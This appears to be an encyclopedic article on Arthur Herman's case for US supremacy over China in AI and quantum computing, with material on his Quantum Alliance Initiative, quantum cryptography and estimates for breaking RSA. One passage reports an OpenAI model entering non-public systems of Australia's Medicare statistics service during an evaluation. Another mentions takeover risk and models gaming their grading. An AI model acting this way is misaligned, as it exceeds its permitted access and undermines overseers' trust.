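# Arthur Herman on the US–China Race in Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Computing

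## From historian to technology strategist: Herman's career and the Quantum Alliance Initiative

Arthur Herman (born 1956) is an American historian who turned to writing about defence technology in mid-career. He argues that American security depends on beating China in both artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing. He thinks the United States can win by letting private industry lead, as he believes it did in the Second World War.

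Herman argued much of the quantum half of this case as founder and director of the Quantum Alliance Initiative (QAI), a programme at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. Several companies that joined QAI sell protection against the threat it publicised, so his career and his argument are hard to judge separately.

### From intellectual history to defence policy

Herman earned his doctorate in history at Johns Hopkins University, with a dissertation on the political thought of French Huguenots, and taught at Georgetown and George Mason, among other universities. In *The Idea of Decline in Western History* (1997), he examined thinkers from Nietzsche to Toynbee who expected the West to fail, and disagreed with them. *How the Scots Invented the Modern World* (2001) was a bestseller, and *Gandhi and Churchill* (2008) was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize. Herman tends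 to explain large events through exceptional individuals, and he did so again in *Freedom's Forge* (2012), about the businessmen behind American war production. That book became the model for his later advice on technology.

Herman joined Hudson in 2014, according to American Global Strategies, a consultancy that Robert O'Brien co-founded. Herman was a senior adviser to O'Brien, who was National Security Advisor in Donald Trump's first term. *Dr. Arthur Herman*, a speaker biography from the defence software company Govini's 2025 conference, dates that job to 2020–21.

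Herman probably left Hudson in 2025 or early 2026. Hudson Institute's page *Arthur Herman* now lists him as a former senior fellow but gives no leaving date. Hudson still listed him as QAI's director at an event on 9 December 2024, and the Govini biography places him at Hudson in 2025. By April 2026, the biography accompanying his new book at the Civitas Institute, a research centre at the University of Texas at Austin, no longer mentioned the Hudson post. The Civitas Institute's staff page, *Arthur Herman*, is out of date and still places him at both institutions.

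Herman is now a senior research fellow at Civitas. He is also the founder and chief executive of Freedom's Forge Solutions, a technology consultancy, according to *Founder's Fire* (Competitive Enterprise Institute, 2026), a notice for a July 2026 forum on his book of the same name. The book divides American history between founders, who build things in times of crisis, and the managers who inherit their work and often stifle it. Herman (2026) counts George Washington, Henry Ford, Elon Musk and Donald Trump among the founders.

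### Qubits, public keys and two kinds of defence

An ordinary computer works with bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer works with qubits, which are physical systems, such as trapped ions or superconducting circuits, whose state can be a weighted combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures it. Qubits can also become entangled, which means that describing each one separately doesn't capture their joint state. A full description of *n* entangled qubits takes up to 2ⁿ numbers.

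In a Forbes column for World Quantum Day, apparently in 2022, which Hudson Institute republished, Herman wrote that a machine with only 300 entangled qubits could carry out more calculations at once than the universe has atoms. The arithmetic is sound, since 2³⁰⁰ is about 10⁹⁰ and the observable universe has an estimated 10⁸⁰ or so atoms. But the claim is misleading, because measuring 300 qubits yields only 300 ordinary bits, and everything else in the joint state is lost. A quantum computer beats an ordinary one only where someone has found an algorithm that makes wrong answers cancel and right ones reinforce each other. Today's physical qubits are also error-prone, so engineers must combine many of them into one reliable logical qubit before a long calculation can run.

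In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, which threatens public-key encryption. In such a system each user has a public key, which anyone may see, and a secret private key. Working out the private key from the public one would mean solving a problem, such as factoring a very large number, that ordinary computers cannot solve in practice. Public-key methods let two strangers agree on a secret over an open network and let a computer check that a software update or payment order comes from its supposed sender. Online banking, web traffic and much government communication rely on them. A large enough quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would recover the private keys. Herman and others call the day such a machine exists Q-Day.

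Two technologies could replace the public-key cryptography that Shor's algorithm breaks. Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) keeps the general scheme but uses mathematical problems that no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently. It runs on ordinary computers, so an organisation can install it as a software update, though finding every place that needs updating takes years. Quantum key distribution (QKD) relies on physics. One party sends the other light in quantum states, and anyone who intercepts the light disturbs it. The two parties compare a sample of their results and throw the key away if they find too many errors. QKD requires special transmitters and detectors and a suitable optical link, but the security of the key does not depend on an assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard.

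### The Quantum Alliance Initiative

QAI grew out of a symposium that Herman organised in Washington on 17 October 2017. The event page, Hudson Institute's *The Coming Quantum Revolution* (2017), already contains the main points of his later argument: America "cannot afford to lose" the race to the first quantum computer, quantum computing poses a severe threat to nearly all encrypted data, and quantum cybersecurity is the answer. Some speakers came from government bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was then beginning to choose PQC standards. Others came from companies with a commercial interest in the field, including the encryption firm ISARA, the Korean operator SK Telecom, and the quantum computer makers D-Wave and IonQ.

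Herman and the Hudson Institute's press office both say QAI was founded in 2018. NTT Research, whose scientists took part in a later QAI conference, gives 2017, but Herman and Hudson are the better sources. The 2017 date probably refers to the symposium.

QAI's prospectus, which TelecomTV quoted in *Quantum Alliance Initiative urges US government to collaborate on universal quantum computer*, argued that private industry should lead in building the quantum computer, with little regulation. But it said the government had to take a central role in developing and deploying quantum cybersecurity to defend against it, because market forces "have not and will not" push companies to develop that security in time. This is a notable concession from Herman, who as a historian credits business with winning a war. The prospectus recommended combining three layers of protection: quantum random numbers,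 quantum-resistant algorithms (PQC) and quantum communication networks.

When the network security firm Quantum Xchange (2021) announced that it had joined QAI, it described the initiative's mission as making American companies, agencies and infrastructure safe from quantum attack by 2025. The country missed that deadline. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future* (2026) reports that an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 requires federal bodies to move the most important systems to quantum-resistant key exchange by 2030 and to quantum-resistant signatures by 2031.

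QAI's most concrete work was a set of draft technical standards. On 6 and 7 December 2018, 18 organisations from eight countries met at Hudson and agreed recommendations for QKD and for quantum random number generators, which use quantum processes to produce the unpredictable numbers needed for keys. The signatories listed in Hudson Institute (2019) included Hudson itself, two universities, a US Navy research centre and the defence contractor Harris. Makers of quantum-security equipment were also prominent: ID Quantique, MagiQ, Qubitekk, Quantum Xchange, QuintessenceLabs and SK Telecom. The Swiss firm ID Quantique, which sells both kinds of device, led the drafting. Herman presented the result as a "foundational 1.0 version" for users to adopt while larger standards bodies did their work.

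The group sent its drafts to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, for a meeting in Geneva in January 2019. Hudson and ID Quantique both wrote of a breakthrough, and ID Quantique called the drafts the first-ever standards for the two technologies. The drafts were still proposals, for which the ITU had accepted the work items in September 2018. ID Quantique's *A major step in standardization of quantum random number generators* traces the random-number text to a draft that the company and SK Telecom created at the ITU that September, three months before the group met at Hudson.

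The random-number proposal became an ITU standard, *Quantum noise random number generator architecture* (2019), which was approved on 13 November 2019 and remains in force. The QKD work took longer. Inside Quantum Technology reported in *ID Quantique and SK Telecom Lead International Standardization of Quantum-Safe Technology* that a technical report on QKD security, which sets no binding requirements, was approved at an online meeting in March 2020. According to ID Quantique, two QKD standards reached consent, the step before final approval, later that year. Herman has since called the project a landmark for quantum science. The dates suggest QAI played a more modest role, gathering an industry coalition behind texts that two of its members were already taking through the ITU.

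Little is visible of QAI after the December 2024 event. Whether Hudson kept the programme going once Herman left is unclear.

### Members with products to sell

Herman has named ID Quantique, SK Telecom, ISARA, IonQ and India's QNu Labs as current or past members, and IonQ's co-founder Christopher Monroe sat on QAI's advisory board. Quantum eMotion, a Canadian maker of quantum random number technology, joined in August 2021, according to a press release in The Quantum Insider, *Quantum eMotion Joins the Hudson Institute's Quantum Alliance Initiative* (2021). Quantum Xchange joined that November. Its announcement mentions no fee or donation, so the size of any financial tie is unclear.

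QAI members had a clear commercial interest in Herman's advocacy. In his World Quantum Day column, he told private companies that they could turn "right now" to ISARA, QuSecure, Quantum eMotion and others for protection. He had identified ISARA as an early QAI member a few lines earlier, but did not mention that Quantum eMotion was one too.

The conflict looks most serious over quantum key distribution (QKD), because the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, advises against it. In October 2020 the agency judged QKD impractical for the networks that carry classified and other sensitive government data, and called mathematical algorithms the better alternative (NSA, 2020). NSA's *Quantum key distribution and quantum key cryptography* gives the reasons. QKD is a partial solution, since it produces a key but cannot by itself prove who is at the other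 end of the line. It needs special equipment, which is harder to patch or upgrade than software. Long-distance networks usually need relay stations that handle the keys, which adds cost and the risk of insider attacks.

European agencies have come to a similar view. In their *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution*, France's ANSSI, Germany's BSI, the Netherlands' NLNCSA and the Swedish Armed Forces found QKD currently usable only in niche cases. Opinion had changed little by July 2026, when an analyst told FedTech, for *How QKD Detects Eavesdropping*, that the NSA wanted to go "wholesale" to PQC and that QKD remained to some extent unproven.

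Sych, Kodukhov and colleagues (2023) responded directly to the NSA's criticisms of QKD in *Applicability of QKD*, stressing that the method is provably secure. They work for Terra Quantum, a quantum technology company, so they too may have a conflict of interest. The two sides are also partly addressing different questions, since the proofs cover an idealised exchange of quantum states, while the NSA's objections concern real equipment, relays and budgets. Those practical concerns matter more to a government choosing what to install.

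In Herman's defense, QAI was not defying published official advice in 2018, because the NSA kept its guidance inside government until almost two years after the Hudson meeting. QAI also did not promote QKD alone, since the prospectus recommended quantum-resistant algorithms, which ISARA sells. In *What's Next For Quantum In 2021*, Herman praised NIST's progress on PQC and noted the NSA's interest in it, but he left out the agency's verdict on QKD, which was by then a few months old. In the later column, he wrote that ID Quantique and other vendors had proved that their tools work.

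The accusation that QAI was a front for QKD sellers does not hold up well. But companies selling PQC and those selling QKD both benefit when customers expect Q-Day soon, so QAI's membership is more of a reason to check its forecasts and damage estimates than to check its choice of technology. At QAI's January 2020 conference on cooperation with Japan, the physicist Yoshihisa Yamamoto of NTT Research, a guest, raised a similar concern. He criticised "over-selling attitudes within the quantum community" and warned of grave risk in being less than truthful.

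### Three laws, and how far he shaped them

American Global Strategies credits Herman with having been asked to advise on three pieces of quantum legislation. The evidence is uneven.

The National Quantum Initiative Act, which President Trump signed in December 2018, set aside about $1.2 billion for quantum research and required a national strategy. Herman says QAI helped the Quantum Industry Coalition, a trade group led by the lawyer Paul Stimers, shape the act's language. This is plausible, since Stimers spoke at the 2017 symposium, where the programme included the merits of such an initiative. However, Herman's recollection does not establish which words, if any, came from QAI.

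The consultancy also wrongly says that the Act was signed in 2019 and reauthorized in 2022. It may be thinking of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which added some quantum programmes. The original authorization expired in September 2023, as the Quantum Industry Coalition (2026) noted in a letter urging Congress to renew it. Herman chaired a discussion of the reauthorization bill in December 2024. The event notice, Hudson Institute's *Reauthorizing the National Quantum Initiative* (2024), describes the bill as still awaiting approval by Congress and the president.

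Senators reintroduced the National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act in January 2026, and the Senate Commerce Committee passed it unanimously on 14 April, according to Senator Todd Young's office in *Led by Young and Cantwell, National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act Unanimously Passes* (2026). The House science committee approved a different version, H.R. 8462, which left floor votes and a compromise text still to come, as Quantum Computing Report explained in *House committee passes their version of the U.S. National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization*. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have attached the renewal to the annual defence bill. On 10 November, Senator Ben Ray Luján, a cosponsor, was still talking about quantum legislation as future work, according to Johnson (2026) in *The US wants its quantum lead to turn into factories*. Renewal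 had apparently not happened three years after the lapse.

The only evidence that Herman advised on the Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act of 2022 is the consultancy's biography, in the same sentence that contains the two mistakes about the earlier law. The Act requires federal agencies to list their vulnerable encryption and plan a move to PQC. If Herman did advise on it, he was helping with a law that favours software over the hardware some of QAI's members sell.

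Herman's documented role in the Defense Quantum Acceleration Act was as an endorser. Senator Marsha Blackburn and Representative Elise Stefanik introduced the bill in April 2024 to speed quantum technology into military use. *Blackburn, Stefanik Introduce Bill Ensuring DoD Prioritizes Quantum Development* (2024), published by Blackburn's office, quotes him calling it "landmark legislation" alongside statements from D-Wave, IBM, IonQ and the Quantum Industry Coalition. The following month, the House Armed Services Committee put similar language into its draft defence bill, including a quantum strategy and a centre to move the technology out of the laboratory (Axios, 2024). The Senate version was reintroduced in April 2025 as S. 1346, and Congress Docket's *Defense Quantum Acceleration Act of 2025* (2025) shows no action after its referral to the Senate Armed Services Committee that day. In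 September 2025, Blackburn offered the text as an amendment to the next defence bill, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers have filed nearly a dozen quantum amendments to FY26 NDAA* (2025).

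## Why he says America must win the AI race with China

Herman made the AI half of his case in two essays. Tablet's *How to Win the AI War* appeared in 2023, when ChatGPT had just made AI a political issue, and deals mostly with American mistakes. A longer article on Chinese intentions followed in the magazine Commentary in 2024, and the Hudson Institute republished it. Together they give this argument:

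1. China directs its AI work towards surveillance and military power.
2. Civil-military fusion, China's policy of making civilian research available to its armed forces, gives the army whatever private firms build.
3. International rules will not restrain Beijing.
4. A pause in American AI research would therefore help only China.
5. So the United States needs a national strategy that aims at supremacy in AI.

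Rejecting a pause doesn't rule out settling for a modest lead, or for parity. Herman argues that America must win because he thinks China wants to replace liberal societies with a "totalitarian template". He writes that the Soviet Union had similar ambitions but never had the scientific and economic means to carry them out, and that China does.

### Go, Xinjiang and the Chinese army

Herman dates China's turn to AI from 25 May 2017, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, defeated the Chinese champion Ke Jie at go, the national board game. Beijing had banned live coverage to avoid public humiliation. Less than two months after the match, the central government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set targets for 2020 and 2025 and aimed to make China the world's centre of AI innovation by 2030.

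The plan was ambitious, but this match probably did not cause it, since a national plan usually takes longer than two months to draft. If go started China's AI drive, the more likely trigger was AlphaGo's earlier win over the Korean player Lee Sedol in March 2016, which Herman notes more than 280 million Chinese viewers watched. His investment figures also support an unbroken surge less well than he suggests. They show that China attracted 48% of the world's AI venture funding in 2017 but just under a fifth of private AI investment in 2021.

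Herman's evidence is strongest on Xinjiang, where the Chinese government represses the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. He describes thousands of police checkpoints, 160,000 cameras in the capital, Urumqi, and a police database of faces, irises, voices, blood samples and DNA. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app and found that it flags people for things like spending time abroad or using a lot of electricity, and alerts the police, who investigate. Herman adds that AI companies can use the data to improve their algorithms, and that China sells the same capabilities to other autocratic governments.

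On the military side he relies on Koichiro Takagi, a Hudson scholar, who finds that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is interested in four uses of AI:

- unmanned weapons that operate on their own, including drone swarms
- machine learning that sifts large amounts of data, such as readings from undersea sensors around China
- faster command decisions, with software comparing options on several fronts at once
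- "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to act on the brains of opponents so that they lose the will to fight

Herman is more careful here than his opening paragraphs suggest. He is sceptical about cognitive warfare, and he reports that experts expect the PLA to keep to data processing and drones for now. He notes that some in Chinese military circles worry about AI in nuclear strategy, because it could start a confrontation faster than people could stop it. His most speculative claim is that China could use AI to design diseases that harm a particular race. He supports this with Chinese officers' stated interest in biotechnology and a project on mouse embryos, neither of which shows that anyone is building such a weapon.

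Herman's two essays also conflict over central control. In Tablet, he describes AI as a "bottom up" revolution that central control would stifle, but in Commentary he argues that central control is what makes China dangerous, because the country with the clearest idea of where it is going will win. If the Tablet essay is right about innovation, Beijing's methods should be holding China back.

### Money, judges and ownership

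Three of Herman's factual claims about China go further than the evidence he gives for them.

In both essays, Herman writes that Xi Jinping "set aside" $150 billion in 2017 or soon after to make China the first AI-driven nation. China's 2017 plan called for a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, about $150 billion at the exchange rate of the time, but that was a target for the industry's size, not money the government had to set aside. Herman names no source and may have had another figure in mind, but he most likely mistook this target for government funding.

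He also writes that China's Supreme Court requires judges to follow the advice of an AI system or justify themselves in writing, so that no judge dares to exercise independent judgment. He quotes the director of the court's information centre as saying that the system now connects to every working judge's desk. That shows how widely the courts have installed the system, but it is little evidence of how often judges defer to it. The court's December 2022 guidance treats AI output as reference material and leaves the decision and the responsibility with the judge. The court could still require judges to explain departures from the software, which would put real pressure on them but fall well short of the automated justice Herman describes.

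Herman's claim about ownership varies in strength. In the Commentary essay, he says that anything private companies develop in AI "automatically belongs" to the PLA under Chinese law. In an interview with the broadcaster NTD, he says it belongs to the government and the military "if they need that capability". In Tablet, he says only that the law makes virtually all such work support the armed forces and intelligence services. He cites no statute for any of these claims. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work, which gives the state a lot of leverage but does not transfer ownership. Herman's own examples also suggest a looser arrangement than ownership, since the PLA would hardly need to found joint laboratories with universities if it already owned their results.

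The version Herman gave NTD is the most defensible, and it is strong enough for his argument. A Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse the army, whereas Google, as he points out, withdrew from a Pentagon project when its employees objected.

### Why he does not fear the machines

Herman thinks the American debate about AI focuses on the wrong dangers, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most researchers use the term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, but Herman uses it for machines that decide to replace humanity, and he calls that a fantasy left over from the *Terminator* films.

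Herman's reasoning starts from machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict what comes next. More data makes the predictions more accurate. Herman follows the AI scientist Erik Larson, who argued in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that associating data points never produces knowledge of cause and effect, which real intelligence needs. Herman concludes that machines will always be inferior to people at "thinking, imagining, or creating". He takes from the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb the idea that AI predicts and a person judges. On this view, better AI gives people more options and leaves the choice to them.

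The word "permanent" has proved wrong. As early as May 2025, Google DeepMind announced a new mathematical method found by AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and software tests them. The method multiplies two 4×4 grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. This result refutes Herman's claim about creating, though Larson's point about causes in the physical world may survive it because the result is in pure mathematics.

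Machine prediction and human judgment have also become harder to separate, because companies now run AI models as agents that choose their own steps in long tasks. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. This is far from machines replacing humanity, but in Herman's account the software lays out options and a person picks one, whereas this model was acting inside a real outside system.

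Some experts take seriously the possibility of an AI takeover, which Herman dismisses. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned of one. One worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading. The warning may prove wrong, but Herman does not answer it by pointing out that AI is far from human consciousness, because a model could learn to game its grading without being conscious.

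His optimism about jobs has held up better so far. He objects that forecasts of mass unemployment, such as Goldman Sachs's estimate of 300 million jobs lost or displaced, leave out the jobs that AI will create. This is unfair to the World Economic Forum, which he also cites. Its 2020 report expected 85 million roles to disappear and 97 million new ones to emerge. In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson wrote in a Hoover Institution working paper (Ferguson 2026) that AI unemployment had still not materialised and might never do so.

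Herman acknowledges that deep learning can startle its creators with the speed of its results, and that criminals or hostile states could use deepfake videos to disrupt an election. He wants AI development to speed up so that defenders get tools to counter fakes sooner. He distrusts regulation because he thinks it serves the people who write it. In his view, OpenAI's Sam Altman volunteered for rules that would favour OpenAI, while officials saw a chance to control an industry they do not understand.

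Herman does not appear to have revisited these views in a signed essay since 2024. His 2026 book *Founder's Fire* carries its history of American business up to "the quest for AI", according to the Washington Free Beacon review *America's Vision Statement*. The consultancy American Global Strategies makes a case much like his in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, but names no author, so the document is poor evidence of Herman's current views.

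### How large the American lead is

In 2023 Herman cited a warning by Eric Schmidt, Google's former CEO, that the United States was steadily losing its AI arms race with China. In late 2026 the United States was still ahead. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), the China analyst Dan Wang puts the best American laboratories six to nine months ahead of their Chinese rivals, with about seven times as much computing capacity. He thinks the computing gap is widening, because American export controls keep the best chips out of China and competitive Chinese chips are at least a decade away.

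Other measures make the race look closer. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), takes its figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. On a public leaderboard where users compare two chatbots' answers, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. The article puts the difference at 2.7% and concludes that China has basically closed the gap. That percentage means little because the ratings have no natural zero, and adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink it without changing any result. A 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model about 55% of the time. That is close, but the leaderboard measures which answers people like and can miss differences on long, difficult tasks.

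China leads more clearly in use, at least on one platform. On OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models handled about three times as much text as American ones in September 2026, according to Huxiu. A year earlier, American models had 76% of the traffic. This shift supports Herman's concern about Chinese technology spreading abroad more than his concern about who has the most advanced models.

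Wang's account also bears on the tension between Herman's two essays. Wang used to think that China's "engineering state" had the long-run advantage because it can concentrate resources. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electricity capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States. He has since grown more doubtful, partly because the heads of Chinese laboratories know that Beijing can turn on them as it did on the entrepreneur Jack Ma in 2020. This is evidence for Herman's view in the Tablet essay that central control is bad for innovation.

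It is weaker evidence for leaving everything to the market, because export controls are a government intervention and Wang says they are a major reason China is short of chips. But American Global Strategies wrote that controls on general-purpose AI technology may no longer be useful.

### Whether "race" is the right word

Herman assumes that AI is a race between states. Critics say this framing misdescribes what China is doing. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* faults the US government for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor", and Klaassen and McDonald, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, object to a winner-takes-all contest over who trains the most powerful model and gets closest to AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this view to policy circles that believed AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly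 and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Wang notes that Beijing has put more emphasis on using AI in manufacturing.

This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Herman, because he never believed in AGI. He describes a race to put AI into weapons, police systems and industry, which is closer to what China is doing. His claim that all of China's AI research serves "global hegemony" is weaker, since he also quotes McKinsey's forecast of Chinese growth in cars, logistics and health care. He replies that civilian projects have military applications too. An automated shipyard can build warships, but it is harder to see a military use for hospital software.

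Treating AI as a race also encourages haste. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do what people intend. Herman weighs the risks similarly and attributes calls for a moratorium to a "failure of nerve". He proposes faster development, which makes some sense for deepfakes, where better detection helps. But for models that stray into outside systems, as OpenAI's did, faster deployment mostly creates more chances for something to go wrong.

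The best argument for racing is that a country that loses its lead might never regain it. Thiessen (2026), in the Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most*, takes this argument from Chris Brose, the president of Anduril. Anduril sells autonomous weapons, so it has a financial interest in the question. During the Cold War, the United States could close a missile gap by building more missiles. But better AI helps to build the next generation of AI, so a country that fell behind would improve more slowly than the leader.

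Herman cannot easily use this argument, because it needs machines that can do creative research, and he thinks such machines are impossible. He compares AI with steam, electricity and nuclear technology instead. Those examples show that leading is valuable, but rivals caught up. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb only four years after the United States did. If Herman accepted Brose's premise, he would also have to take the danger of losing control seriously. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, agrees that America cannot just stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

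Critics also fear that racing prevents cooperation on shared dangers. One such danger came to light in September 2026, when CNN reported, according to Huxiu, that an American military analyst had used a chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship and that it had wrongly identified nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and called off the operation. The case fits Herman's distinction between prediction and judgment, since a person caught the error, but only at the last moment.

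Herman responds to the idea of cooperation by arguing that China uses international bodies for its own ends. He cites leaked documents from 2019 that showed Chinese influence over facial-recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, where his Quantum Alliance Initiative had sent drafts that January. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) also oppose international limits in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Rapley (2026) suggests in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that Xi might answer an American request to slow down by telling Washington to deal with its own runaway AI.

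After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments nevertheless announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would count as an incident, according to EconoTimes.

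These steps show that rivals can compete and still cooperate a little, a possibility Herman does not allow for in his essays. They do not show that he was wrong about a pause, because neither side accepted any limit on what it may build. Beijing is also not the only government resisting rules. When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's call was easy to make, and it may not reflect what the PLA does. Bessent said afterwards that the two men had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Either country would find it hard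 to verify that the other was keeping this promise.

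## The warning about Q-Day: forecasts, damage estimates and the move to new encryption

Herman's warning about quantum computers is easier to test than his warning about Chinese AI because he gave a date. In *Q-Day Is Coming Sooner Than We Think*, a 2021 Forbes column that Hudson Institute republished, he wrote that quantum codebreaking was "more likely" to be four to five years away than ten. That meant 2025 or 2026, and no such machine has appeared, at least in public. He correctly predicted that estimates of the machine's size would fall, but he also expected quantum annealers to provide a shortcut, which looks like a mistake.

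### How Shor's algorithm breaks RSA

RSA is one of the most common forms of public-key encryption. Its public key contains a number, N, that is the product of two secret primes. In the standard RSA-2048 version, N has up to 617 digits (Farkas, 2026, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*). Anyone who finds the two primes can work out the private key. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), the best method for ordinary computers would take about 2¹¹² operations, which is far too many to be practical.

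Shor's algorithm looks for a repeating pattern instead of searching for the primes directly. With N = 21, it works like this:

1. Pick a number at random, say 2. Raise it to successive powers and keep only the remainder after dividing by 21. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then they repeat.
2. Find the length of the cycle, which is 6.
3. Raise 2 to half that power, which gives 2³ = 8.
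4. Take the numbers on either side, 7 and 9, and find the largest factor each shares with 21. These are 7 and 3, the two primes.

In general, if the cycle has length r, then gʳ − 1 is a multiple of N and equals (g^(r/2) − 1)(g^(r/2) + 1). Each bracket is usually a multiple of one of N's prime factors. The method fails if r is odd or if the second bracket is a multiple of N, but Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, note that a random choice of g works at least half the time. If g fails, the user picks another number.

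An ordinary computer can do every step except finding the length of the cycle, which for RSA-2048 is much too long to count. A quantum computer puts the exponent into a superposition of a huge range of values and computes the remainders for all of them together. The quantum Fourier transform then makes the values that do not fit the cycle cancel out. Measurement gives a number that an ordinary computer can use to work out the cycle's length.

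Herman described a quantum computer's threat to public encryption as the ability to "factorize the large prime numbers" that protect it. The computer would instead factor the product of two large primes, since a prime has no factors except itself and 1. He also wrote "2028-bit" for 2048-bit RSA, but neither error affects his argument.

Shor's method also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much web traffic and Bitcoin. Elliptic-curve keys are shorter, typically 256 bits, so a smaller quantum computer could break them. Symmetric encryption, in which both sides already share a secret key, is much more resistant to quantum attack. The best known quantum attack on one common version, AES-256, would take around 2¹²⁸ steps.

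### Why stolen data matters before Q-Day

An eavesdropper can record an encrypted conversation today, including the public-key messages used to agree on a secret key, and store it until a quantum computer can break the encryption. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and Townsend (2026), in *Quantum and Cybersecurity*, treats it as a threat alongside Q-Day itself. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), the executive order President Trump signed in June, cites it as a reason to act.

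This is the best argument for hurrying, and it does not depend on Herman's date. If a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years and needs five years to replace its encryption, a quantum computer that arrives within the next 25 years could expose some of those records.

The threat has limits. Forging a digital signature on a software update requires a working quantum computer at the time of the attack, so collecting data in advance doesn't help. Many modern connections also create a new key for each session, so an attacker would have to run the machine roughly once per recorded session. If each run takes days or months, only the most valuable secrets will be worth decrypting.

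### Why a logical qubit needs so many physical ones

Most estimates assume that a physical qubit makes an error about once every thousand operations. Factoring an RSA-2048 number takes billions of operations, so without error correction, errors would make the machine's output useless almost immediately.

The usual remedy for qubit errors is a surface code, which spreads one logical qubit across a grid of physical ones. The machine repeatedly measures joint properties of neighbouring qubits, such as whether two of them agree, because measuring each qubit individually would destroy the logical qubit's state. A change in the results indicates an error without revealing the encoded data.

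Fowler, Mariantoni and colleagues (2012), in *Surface codes*, estimated that factoring a 2,000-bit number would take about a billion physical qubits. The calculation would need 4,000 logical qubits of 14,500 physical qubits each, or 58 million in total, which is less than 6% of the machine. Most of the rest would produce special quantum states that the arithmetic uses up.

Herman's column confuses logical and physical qubits. He wrote that 4,099 "stable" qubits could break RSA-2048 in ten seconds, and that Google's Bristlecone chip already had 72. Bristlecone's 72 were physical qubits, so he should have compared them with the millions of physical qubits in the estimates.

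The ten-second estimate is also wrong. Herman's figure of 4,099 qubits matches a circuit from 2002 that, according to Gidney and Ekerå, needs 2n + 3 logical qubits to factor an n-bit number. That circuit needs about 600 trillion basic operations, so it would have to perform 60 trillion a second to finish in ten seconds. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, by Google's Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), describes a fast superconducting machine that would perform about 65,000 a second.

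### How far the estimates have fallen

In 2019, Gidney and Ekerå cut the estimated requirement for breaking 2048-bit RSA to 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut it by another factor of 20 without assuming better hardware. Gidney used approximate arithmetic that needs only about 1,400 logical qubits, and packed the idle ones more tightly, at 430 physical qubits each instead of 1,352. He also found a way to make the special states the computation needs with fewer resources. The attack would take most of a week, however, instead of eight hours.

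Two papers from March 2026 lowered the figures again, mainly for elliptic curves. Babbush and colleagues assumed hardware much like Gidney's. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, assumed qubits made of atoms that lasers can move during the calculation. Any atom can then interact with any other, which allows much denser error correction, but each round of correction takes about a thousand times as long.

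In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gave a low estimate of what it would take to break RSA itself. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits whose hardware suppresses one of the two main kinds of error.

| Estimate | Year | Target | Physical qubits | Run time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
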